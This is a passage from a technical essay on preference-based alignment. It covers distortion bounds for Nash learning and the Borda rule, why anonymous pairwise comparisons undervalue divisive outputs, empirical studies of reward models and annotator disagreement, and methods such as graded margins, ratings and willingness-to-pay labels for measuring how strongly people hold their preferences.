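In practice, developers approach this through self-play, training the model against successive versions of itself. For a short list of outputs and no closeness penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, which voting theorists have known about since the 1960s. It is a set of probabilities for choosing among the outputs that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other set of probabilities. If one output beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If majorities run in a circle, with $x$ beating $y$, $y$ beating $z$ and $z$ beating $x$, it picks each of the three some of the time.

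If each reader always made the same choice between the same two outputs, Nash learning would produce S every time, because S beats both D and F. It does recover some divisive outputs, such as the earlier one that 60% of people valued at 10 and the rest at 0, because a majority prefers that output to each alternative.

The proof that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion is short. Call the slope of the logistic curve at its centre $L$ (it is 1/4), and its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ $\ell$. For any person, the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ exceeds one half by at most $\eta\,(L\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y))$. The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality survives averaging over people, which the logistic function itself does not. A Nash-trained model wins at least half the time against every opponent, including the one with the highest average utility. If $U_N$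 is the average utility of the Nash-trained model and $U^\star$ is the highest achievable, then

$$0 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,U_N - \ell\,U^\star\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{U^\star}{U_N} \le \frac{L}{\ell}$$

and $L/\ell$ is exactly the floor that applies to every method. For the Borda rule, Gölz and colleagues have to compare the winner with the best output by way of all the other candidates. They use the approximation twice, and the bound gets squared. The Nash guarantee also holds when the model must stay close to its starting point, provided the opponents must stay equally close, and it doesn't depend on how often annotators see each pair.

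None of this ensures that a model will produce output $a$. When every comparison is split 50–50, every lottery solves the game, including those that never pick $a$. If the majority values the other outputs at 0.11 instead of 0.1, $a$ wins 49% of its comparisons with each of them and a Nash-trained model never produces it, even though its average utility is still about 2.3 times that of any other output. The guarantee at $\eta = 5$ is a factor of 2.53, so it allows the model to discard $a$.

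The 19.9% who love $a$ get no value, because every other output is worth nothing to them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the Nash bound covers the population as a whole but not subgroups. The paper asks whether a system that knows something about its users from their settings or saved instructions could give different groups different lotteries and meet the bound for every group at once.

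### Ordinary data and chatbot leaderboards

A lower bound on distortion shows only that a bad population exists, and real annotators may not resemble it. The construction above needs every pair of outputs to be tied, but real comparisons are often lopsided, and lopsided results are more informative. Under the same assumptions, a majority of at least about 63% at $\eta = 5$, or about 74% at $\eta = 10$, guarantees that the winner of a single pair has the higher average utility. If annotators always choose the output they prefer, only a unanimous result guarantees this. So with moderately noisy annotators, anonymous comparisons can settle many cases, but not close ones such as D against S, at 53%.

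An upper bound is guaranteed only for populations that satisfy the model. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst output over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and Nash learning loses at most a factor of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable. This bound assumes that $\eta$ is the same for everyone and that utilities can be compared across people on a common scale from 0 to 1.

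The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every utility in the construction changes no choices, but it reduces the advantage of $a$ from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 1.1. "Two and a half times as good" is therefore meaningful only once someone has decided what counts as zero utility.

Choosing a method by its worst case also calls for caution. In the older theory, where voters always choose the option they prefer, plurality voting, which counts only first choices, has the lowest distortion of any rule that always picks a single winner. Gölz and colleagues call this one of the theory's unnatural prescriptions, since experts on voting widely disregard plurality. In the same setting, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even rules that may randomize have a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.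 That growth disappears when choices are noisy, which is why Gölz and colleagues think distortion is a more practical standard in that case.

The same analysis applies to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results and ranks the chatbots by their scores. The "population" here is the users together with their prompts. A chatbot that is far better than its rivals for a fifth of requests, perhaps those about tax law, and very slightly worse for the rest could tie with them while being much more useful on average. Gölz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the top-ranked model could be less useful than another on the list by a factor of nearly $\eta$.

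Gölz and colleagues are more worried about how sites such as Chatbot Arena choose the pairs. Their guarantee for the Borda rule assumes that the two contestants are drawn independently. If they are not, the loss from a Bradley-Terry fit can be unlimited, and Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open the empirical question of whether this distorts the actual rankings, and also whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would do better.

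### Asking each person a little more

A 50–50 split can mean that half the people have a strong, lasting preference for one output and half for the other, or that nobody cares and everyone picked at random because they had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity. Developers can reduce it without collecting ratings, by linking two or more choices to the same person or by offering three outputs at once.

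The table uses output $a$ to show what each kind of data adds. It compares the original population with one in which everyone is indifferent, and with a mirror image in which 19.9% hate $a$ and the rest slightly prefer it. The assumptions are that $\eta = 5$, that each person's errors are independent, and that a person offered three outputs picks each with probability proportional to $e^{\eta u}$, the natural extension of Bradley-Terry.

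| Population | $a$ wins one comparison | $a$ wins two comparisons by the same person | $a$ wins a best-of-three choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 19.9% love $a$, the rest mildly dislike it | 50% | 31.0% | 38.3% |
| 19.9% hate $a$, the rest mildly like it | 50% | 31.0% | 36.3% |

Single comparisons can't distinguish any of the three populations. Two linked comparisons show that people disagree about $a$, because the same person tends to choose it both times or reject it both times. But they can't show whether the minority loves or hates $a$, and average utility depends on which is true. A third linked comparison would distinguish these cases, because $a$ would win all three comparisons 24% of the time if the minority loves it and 19% if the minority hates it. The best-of-three choice distinguishes all three populations with one question per person.

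Existing theorems recover more from two comparisons per person because they assume more about people's tastes. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis and by Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik. Both groups use a linear model, in which a person's utility for an output is a weighted sum of its known features, such as length or irreverence. The first group assumes Bradley-Terry choices, and the second assumes that each person always chooses the output with higher utility. Under what the survey calls mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of types of people in the population. Developers could then optimize average utility, Nash welfare or any other way of combining utilities. Under the second group's assumption, though, multiplying all of one person's weights by ten leaves every choice unchanged,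 so developers have to adopt a convention for scaling each person's utilities.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues obtain a similar result for best-of-three choices. In their model, each person has hidden utilities for the outputs. When people choose among three outputs instead of two, the distribution of those utilities can be recovered almost completely, again under structural conditions.

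Collecting linked answers helps only if the training method uses the links. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound holds, however many comparisons each person gives, for any method that almost never chooses an output that loses to every other by majority vote. The Borda rule and Nash learning are both such methods. To choose $a$ in the version where it wins 49% of its comparisons, a developer has to accept an output that loses every head-to-head vote, based on a pattern in who voted for it. Many people would find that hard to accept in an election, but maximizing average utility sometimes requires it.

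Knowing something about the annotators is another way around the problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes methods that infer each annotator's hidden type while tuning a separate model for each type. If developers knew the types from the start, the calculation would be easy. Suppose they could tell the 40 enthusiasts from the other 60 readers. At $\eta = 5$, the first group picks D over S 92.4% of the time and the second 26.9% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by $\eta$ gives a five-point preference for D in the first group and a two-point preference for S in the second, and the weighted average is the correct 0.8 in favour of D. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that this average can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons, but here a single label for each person is enough to recover it. The label has to track taste, though, and everyone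 who shares it has to have roughly the same utilities. If developers sorted the same readers by a trait unrelated to their sense of humour, D would win 53% of the time in both groups, and the calculation would give D a lead of a quarter of a point.

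## Whether divisive outputs are undervalued in practice

The theory predicts that a standard reward model will score a divisive output lower than an uncontroversial one if the divisive output loses most of its comparisons, even when its average utility is higher. Testing this requires comparing many people's ratings of each output with the reward model's scores to find which outputs the model scores too low.

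Most published measurements lack at least one of these, which matters because there are three possible reasons why a chatbot never writes toast D. The reward model may not have captured how intensely the 40 enthusiasts love it. Most people may prefer something else, which may well have higher average utility too. Or tuning may have narrowed the language model's outputs so that it no longer writes anything like D, whatever score D would get.

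### How often people disagree, and about what

Public preference datasets used to have one annotator per comparison, or to publish only a merged label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) released the individual judgments behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked the better response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The paper calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with high disagreement.

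By reading samples from each dataset, the researchers found ten sources of disagreement. A pair can have several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
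| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Errors account for a minority of these disagreements, so treating dissent as noise is usually wrong. But the most common source of disagreement is length, and few people care strongly whether an answer has 50 words or 300. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of how much average utility is at stake.

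When raters disagree about which of two responses is better, their disagreement also doesn't show which response is divisive. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) looks at single responses in the HelpSteer2 data and finds that 24% received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Each response had so few raters that one careless rating could put it in that group, so 24% probably overestimates the share of responses that really divide people.

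### Scores when annotators are split

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. One version learned from the majority label on each pair and the other from every annotator's label. On new pairs, the researchers recorded the win probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
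|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators see a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators diverge | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The reward models scored one response above the other by about as wide a margin when annotators were split as when they agreed. On MultiPref, the margin was widest when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Training on every label narrowed the margin, but by nearly as much on pairs where annotators agreed as on pairs where they were split.

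Part of the problem is hesitancy on the easy pairs. If three of four annotators favour a response, a win probability of 75% is about right, but if all four do, it should be much closer to 100%. The reward models gave similar figures in both situations. A second test measured how often a split pair gets a smaller score gap than an agreed pair, for which guessing would give 50%. The Bradley-Terry models managed 44% to 49%, and two much larger public reward models managed 49% and 40%. (Models that predict a spread of scores did better, at up to 65%.)

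Responses that divide people may often differ in an obvious way, which would help explain this. In one MultiPref pair, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift are 356 and 53 words long. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers will score the longer one far higher whether or not readers agree.

The experiment shows that developers can't use the size of a score gap to tell a consensus from a dispute, but it doesn't show that divisive outputs score too low. The win probability is for whichever response the reward model scores higher, so a reward model that always gave the higher score to the response preferred by a passionate minority could produce the same table.

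The same is true of language models used as judges. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. They also picked out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with a language model as judge. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. They recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would be fairer to models with a consistent refusal policy, but it would leave the benchmarks with even less evidence about how divisive answers fare.

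### Correlation with average ratings

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough ratings of each answer to separate its average rating from the spread. They took 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, which produced 18,750 ratings of single answers from 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons between two answers. They then measured how well the average human judgment correlated with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models. For those 56, the score was how predictable the answer was under each model.

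All three kinds of score tracked people's average judgments substantially less well on the items that divided annotators most, for both ratings and comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that current reward models handle divisive outputs badly, but some of the drop would occur even with a good reward model.

The researchers ranked answers by the entropy of their ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Evenly spread ratings average 3, so the averages of high-entropy answers cluster near the middle and are harder for any predictor to order correctly. These averages are also less certain. With 25 raters, the average has a standard error of 0.3 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

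Entropy is also an awkward measure of divisiveness. Ratings split evenly between 1 and 5 have an entropy of 1 bit, while ratings spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5 have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the milder disagreement gets the higher score. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they chose the contested items in other ways, which reduces this concern more than the other two.

The correlations also fell for answers of similar average quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve disagreement, namely that reward models are oversensitive and give different scores to equally good responses. The scores would then contain meaningless variation, which would matter most when the real differences are small.

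An older and smaller experiment had the same difficulty. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to guess, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The scores of an early public reward model had a correlation of 0.80 with these guesses when the prompt had one correct answer, and 0.57 when it had several. The guesses estimate the share of people who prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it.

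A falling correlation also doesn't indicate whether a reward model scores divisive answers too high or too low. The correlation would drop if the model scored half of them far too high and the other half far too low, and it would also drop if the model scored all of them too low by varying amounts.

### Whose preferences do the scores reflect?

We can't blame the Bradley-Terry formula for ignoring a minority without knowing who supplied the comparisons. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores to percentages, and compared these with how 60 demographic groups had answered. The closeness of the match depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups from best matched to worst was fairly similar across all seven, with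 an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a target group to the prompt did not overcome the biases.

Recording intensity would not fix this problem of representation, because if a group's members rarely annotate, their strong preferences are missing along with their weak ones. The audit also can't measure intensity, because it compares scores with the share of people who chose each answer. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would appear to match a divided public quite well, even if it had learned nothing about that public.

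In graphic design, reward models can fail to predict even the majority's preference. *TASTE* (2026) had five professional designers compare AI-generated designs on nine criteria. Two reward models trained on people's preferences between images agreed with the majority of the designers 54% and 52% of the time, and a general aesthetic scorer agreed 50% of the time, no better than chance. If a reward model gives a low score to a design that these experts love, it is probably because the model was trained on the preferences of people with different tastes.

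Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come closer to isolating what preference training does. They rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made one picture from each version of the caption. The researchers then gave reward models the rewritten caption and checked whether the models scored the picture made from it higher than the picture made from the original.

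HPSv3, a recent reward model for images, did so only 38% of the time. CLIP and BLIP, which match images to text without any preference training, did so 91% and 97% of the time. Several older reward models are built on one of these two, and all did worse, from 85% for PickScore to 57% for HPSv2.1. Because every model scored the same finished pictures, narrowing in the image generators can't explain the difference. A simpler test gave similar results. When a prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry picture above an otherwise similar happy one only 19% of the time.

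HPSv3's training also used only pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Guo and colleagues argue that this discards the cases where unconventional tastes would show up. But they judged correctness by whether a picture fit the request, using a large vision-language model whose judgments agreed well with people's, and didn't ask how much anyone liked the pictures. Most people might well give a blurred photograph a low rating. If so, HPSv3 has learned the majority's preference accurately, and its fault is applying that preference to someone who asked for blur.

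Some of what looks like a failure to appreciate bold writing may be ordinary inaccuracy, which better reward models would reduce without any information about preference intensity. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, chosen so that the difference lay in subjective quality. Standard reward models, which give a score without written reasoning, failed systematically. Those that write out their reasoning first picked the better text 81.8% of the time. Every pair has a designated winner, however, so the benchmark doesn't test texts that split readers.

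### Narrowing during tuning

People often notice that chatbots sound alike and blame reward models. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of small language models as both writers and judges of short stories at three stages of training: the original model, the model after it had learned to imitate example answers, and the model after direct preference optimization. They then used a language model from the other family to measure how predictable the stories were.

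Training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising in one family and about 24% in the other. Nearly all of this drop came when the models learned to imitate examples, before they had seen a single comparison. A loss of intensity in comparisons can't have caused it. (By another measure, how familiar the stories seemed to the family's own fully trained model, the narrowing did continue during preference optimization.)

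The models barely changed as judges. When the researchers asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, they can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Asking which story was more creative gave no usable results, because every trained judge failed a basic check on that question. One preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

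The experiment separates narrowing in the writer from the judge's preferences, which few others do. But its judges are general language models rather than reward models fitted to human comparisons, and an unpredictable story isn't necessarily divisive. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier research that traces some of the narrowing to human annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text, and majority preference explains that part.

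Jiang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that language models give similar answers. They had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times, and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and their metaphors about time appeared to fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver."

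Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how to read these results. In data that the original researchers shared, 90% of the metaphors mentioned a river and only 3% involved weaving, so one idea dominated and many others appeared rarely. They also object to using unrelated answers as the baseline, because two answers to the same request exceed 0.8 in similarity 20% to 32% of the time even when they express different ideas. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Neither paper traces the sameness to reward models.

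Emotional flatness is another common complaint. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of news articles and Reddit posts before and after RLHF. They report that the variance of sentiment, which measures how much the summaries' emotional tone varies, fell by 30% to 40% with RLHF and by 25% to 30% with direct preference optimization. In a small check with 50 pairs of summaries, three annotators also found the RLHF versions more neutral.

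The paper attributes most of this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is hard to accept. A heavier penalty should keep the tuned model's variance closer to the starting model's 0.210, but in the paper's results the variance falls from 0.184 to 0.073 as the penalty grows. The paper also doesn't measure disagreement between annotators, so the summaries may have lost their emotion because nearly everyone prefers a dry summary of the news.

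### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies reports whether divisive outputs score lower than uncontroversial outputs with the same high average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues made that comparison, but with invented utilities.

The data for a real test exist. Besides the ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected, there are those in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026), for which about 15 people rated each of 5,077 AI-generated images on a sliding scale. In that dataset, HPSv3's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with average ratings and 0.40 with individual ones. A correlation of 0.51 is low enough that HPSv3 must put many images in the wrong order for reasons unrelated to divisiveness.

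A researcher could group images or answers by their average human rating and check whether, within each group, the reward model gives lower scores to those whose ratings vary more. Narrowing can't affect the result because the outputs already exist, and a general dislike of divisive outputs can't affect it because the average ratings within each group are equal. But the scores might still be lower because divisive outputs tend to be unusual, and reward models are bad at judging unusual outputs.

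Pairs like D and S, in which the vote and the average conflict, would help to rule this out. On a five-point scale, one answer might get ratings of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2 and the other a 3 from everyone, for averages of 3.2 and 3.0. If reward models consistently scored answers like the first one lower, but did not do the same to equally unusual answers that won their votes, loss of intensity would be the best explanation. The test would need many such pairs, because even with 25 raters the standard error of the first average would be about 0.3, which is larger than the gap. The answers rated by Jiang and colleagues form 5,250 pairs that share a prompt, though only some will have this pattern. The raters would also need to have much the same tastes as the annotators who trained the reward model, or a low score might only reflect the difference in taste.

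## Ways to measure how strongly people prefer an output

Ordinary comparisons record too little to show whether D is worth more than S on average, so developers need other data to find out. They can ask annotators to grade the strength of each preference, score outputs one at a time, or say how much money an improvement would be worth to them. They can also use indirect signs of strong feeling, such as a quick decision. The choice of loss also matters, because some losses make so little use of strength labels that the reward model still scores S above D even after every reader has reported how much they care.

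### Graded choices

Meta made a well-known early attempt to train on strength labels. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, annotators made more than a million comparisons and marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. The developers turned each mark into a margin, $m$, and subtracted it from the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

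They tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, the margin $m$ was 3 for "significantly better" and fell to 2, 1 and 0 for weaker preferences. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, a margin of 3 raises the penalty from 0.13 (with no margin) to 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Without margins, the reward model predicted 62.5% of annotators' choices about helpfulness. Small margins raised this to 63.0% and large ones to 62.9%. The large margins helped most on pairs marked "significantly better", where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which the developers thought might disrupt the next step of training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped margins from its next generation of models because the gains shrank as the dataset grew.

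Accuracy is a poor test for divisive outputs, because it counts a correct prediction the same however much the annotator cared. It is more useful to work out what each loss does when people disagree. Suppose that the 40 enthusiasts mark D as significantly better than S, while the other 60 readers mark S as slightly better than D. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have used such marks, and their formulas give these results:

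| Loss | What the mark changes | D's fitted lead over S |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Nothing | −0.41 |
| Margin | The lead the chosen output needs (3 or 1) | −0.40 |
| Soft label | The target chance of winning (95% or 75%) | +0.12 |
| Scaled | The weight of the comparison (3 or 1) | +0.69 |

The margin barely helps D. Each vote pulls on the gap between the scores with a force of at most 1. Margins raise each enthusiast's pull from 0.60 to 0.97, but they also raise each opponent's from 0.40 to 0.65, so the two sides balance at nearly the same gap as before. Scaling removes that limit and has the same effect as counting each enthusiast's vote three times, which gives D 120 votes to 60.

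These results are fragile. If the 60 readers had called their two-point preference "better" instead of "slightly better", S and D would tie under the scaled loss, and S would lead by 0.12 under the soft labels and by 1.34 under the margins. D's position therefore depends on which words readers choose to describe their preferences and which numbers a developer assigns to those words.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by hand, with no model of how people decide which mark to use. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model learns a threshold $\zeta_k$ for each grade, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ by at least grade $k$ is

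$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \zeta_k\big)$$

They trained three language models on each of two datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. The best version of their method came first in seven of the twelve tests. On held-out pairs with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For a reward model trained with margins, with thresholds fitted afterwards, the figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. So graded labels contain information a reward model can learn, but only roughly. Shifting every training label by one grade hardly changed the benchmark results, because the thresholds moved to compensate. But all annotators share the same thresholds, so someone who calls every small improvement "significantly better" still has more influence than someone who uses the phrase sparingly.

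### Scores for single outputs

Annotators can also score each output by itself, usually from 1 to 5, and developers can train the reward model to predict the score $s$ by minimizing the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

When several people score the same output, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of their scores. If the 100 readers reported their values for the toasts accurately, the reward model would learn the average utilities of 5.8 for D, 5.0 for S and 4.0 for F. The scores also keep the meaning that annotators gave them, so developers can compare answers to different prompts.

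The old objection to this method is that people's scores are noisy and poorly calibrated. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Annotators' rankings from pairwise comparisons correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Harsh scorers are a particular problem when different people score different outputs, since an output may get a low score only because of who scored it. Comparisons avoid this because a person's harshness affects both outputs equally.

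Scores and comparisons can disagree about which of two outputs is better. In examples from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who compared two responses explained their choice by differences between them, such as one being "a bit unnatural". Those who scored the same responses separately mostly wrote about what was good in each. The paper attributes the disagreements to systematic effects of how the question is asked, not to carelessness. If so, collecting more labels would not make the two methods agree.

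*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared ratings with pairwise preferences on the same prompts and responses. Annotators first scored each response in the HelpSteer2 dataset for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. The combined preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. But annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so comparisons picked up differences too small for a five-point scale.

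The researchers then trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy when training starts from the helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5% | 93.0% |
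| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression and scaled comparisons worked about equally well, and the best reward model used both. A further adjustment to its weights raised the figure to 94.1%. The benefit was harder to see in chatbots that Wang and colleagues trained directly on the comparisons. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, with an uncertainty of about 3 points on each score.

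The experiment can't show whether strength labels help divisive outputs, because Wang and colleagues removed most of the disagreement before training. For each pair, they kept the three most similar marks, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded 10% of pairs because even these three marks were too far apart, and another 22% because the rounded average was zero. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

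Suppose five annotators split the same way as the toast readers. Two mark D as much better (3 steps in its favour), and three mark S as slightly better (1 step against D). The average favours D by 0.6 of a step. But the three most similar marks are all for S, so keeping only those would discard both marks for D and teach the reward model that S is slightly better.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for a better answer. They wanted amounts because tuning a language model usually involves trade-offs between prompts. When they followed 100 comparisons through an ordinary training run, performance on 27% of them was worse at the end than at the start. Someone therefore has to decide which improvements matter most, and their theorem shows that no method using only ordinal data, which records which answer people prefer but not by how much, can always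 choose the model a developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 gives the better answer to a grammar question. A developer who cares mainly about medicine wants Model 1, and one who cares mainly about grammar wants Model 2. But both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they would produce the same comparisons. Any method that uses only these comparisons, no matter how many are collected, must choose the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one of them.

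The two developers in this proof represent two possibilities for what one developer might want, not two people sharing a chatbot. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that comparisons fail when people disagree, but Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about average utility covers that case.

To measure strength, Whitfill and Slocum had labellers rank two responses and enter the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse. If the price were any higher, the labeller would rather keep the money. (For some responses, they instead fixed the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked for other values relative to it.) The amount $w$ for moving from $y$ to $y'$ then becomes the target for the difference in scores:

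$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

If the amounts are accurate for every prompt and pair, and each extra dollar is worth the same to the developer, the model that maximizes this reward is the one the developer prefers. If many people supplied amounts, minimizing the squared error would average them. Suppose each enthusiast would pay $5 to have D instead of S, and each of the other readers would pay $2 to have S instead of D. D's fitted reward would then be 0.8 higher than S's, which is the difference in average utility. S would lead F by exactly 1, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to that unanimous pair widens the gap without limit. This calculation makes the large assumption that a dollar is worth the same to every reader.

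Five labellers, mostly undergraduates and freelancers with experience of such work, labelled more than 25,000 pairs of responses for the dataset. Entering an amount took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. Only one person labelled each training pair, so the training data don't show where two people would disagree about the same pair. Several labellers also judged a small separate set, and they agreed about 67% of the time. The labellers didn't pay the amounts they entered. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between real and hypothetical amounts, but that research covered goods other than chatbot answers.

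Each labeller's amounts were divided by their standard deviation to make them comparable across labellers. This corrects for people who use large numbers for everything, but it also shrinks the preferences of people who really care more. If the toast readers supplied amounts for all three pairs, the correction would put S back ahead of D.

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the amounts were more than noise. They trained one model on the amounts and another on ordinary comparisons, and had both predict amounts on held-out pairs. The model trained on amounts had 56% less squared error. The amounts therefore contain information that comparisons lack, although this model had the advantage of being trained on the quantity it had to predict. They also argue that the Bradley-Terry formula must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is less convincing,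 because the formula assumes logistic noise in each choice and doesn't predict how many pairs in a dataset will involve strong preferences.

They then tested whether training on amounts leads to a better choice of model. Labellers gave comparisons, amounts and an overall verdict on two models whose answers differed on only three prompts, and training could only choose a mixture of the two models. In a setting this simple, ordinary direct preference optimization favours the model that wins at least two of the three prompts, while training on amounts favours the model with the larger total. Training on amounts chose the model labellers preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary training. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on amounts was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary training 33.3%. This is good evidence that amounts help with trade-offs between prompts.

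Finally, Whitfill and Slocum tuned a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on each kind of label.

| Test | Ordinary comparisons | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs where the model favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

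Training on amounts didn't make the chatbot right more often overall, but it was right more often when labellers cared more. The benefit depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a lighter penalty, the chatbot trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the other chatbot. With a heavier penalty, both did so 34% of the time. On Arena-Hard, the relative gain was large, but both chatbots lost more than 90% of the time.

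Whitfill and Slocum regard the loss on style as a sign that training on amounts puts effort where it matters. That is reasonable if a style improvement is usually worth a few cents to everyone. But D and S differ only in style, and 40 readers care a great deal about the difference. Whether a method like this would protect D depends on whether such readers are among the labellers, and none of these experiments tested that. (A language model, not the labellers, decided which pairs differed in style.)

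### Ranking preferences by strength

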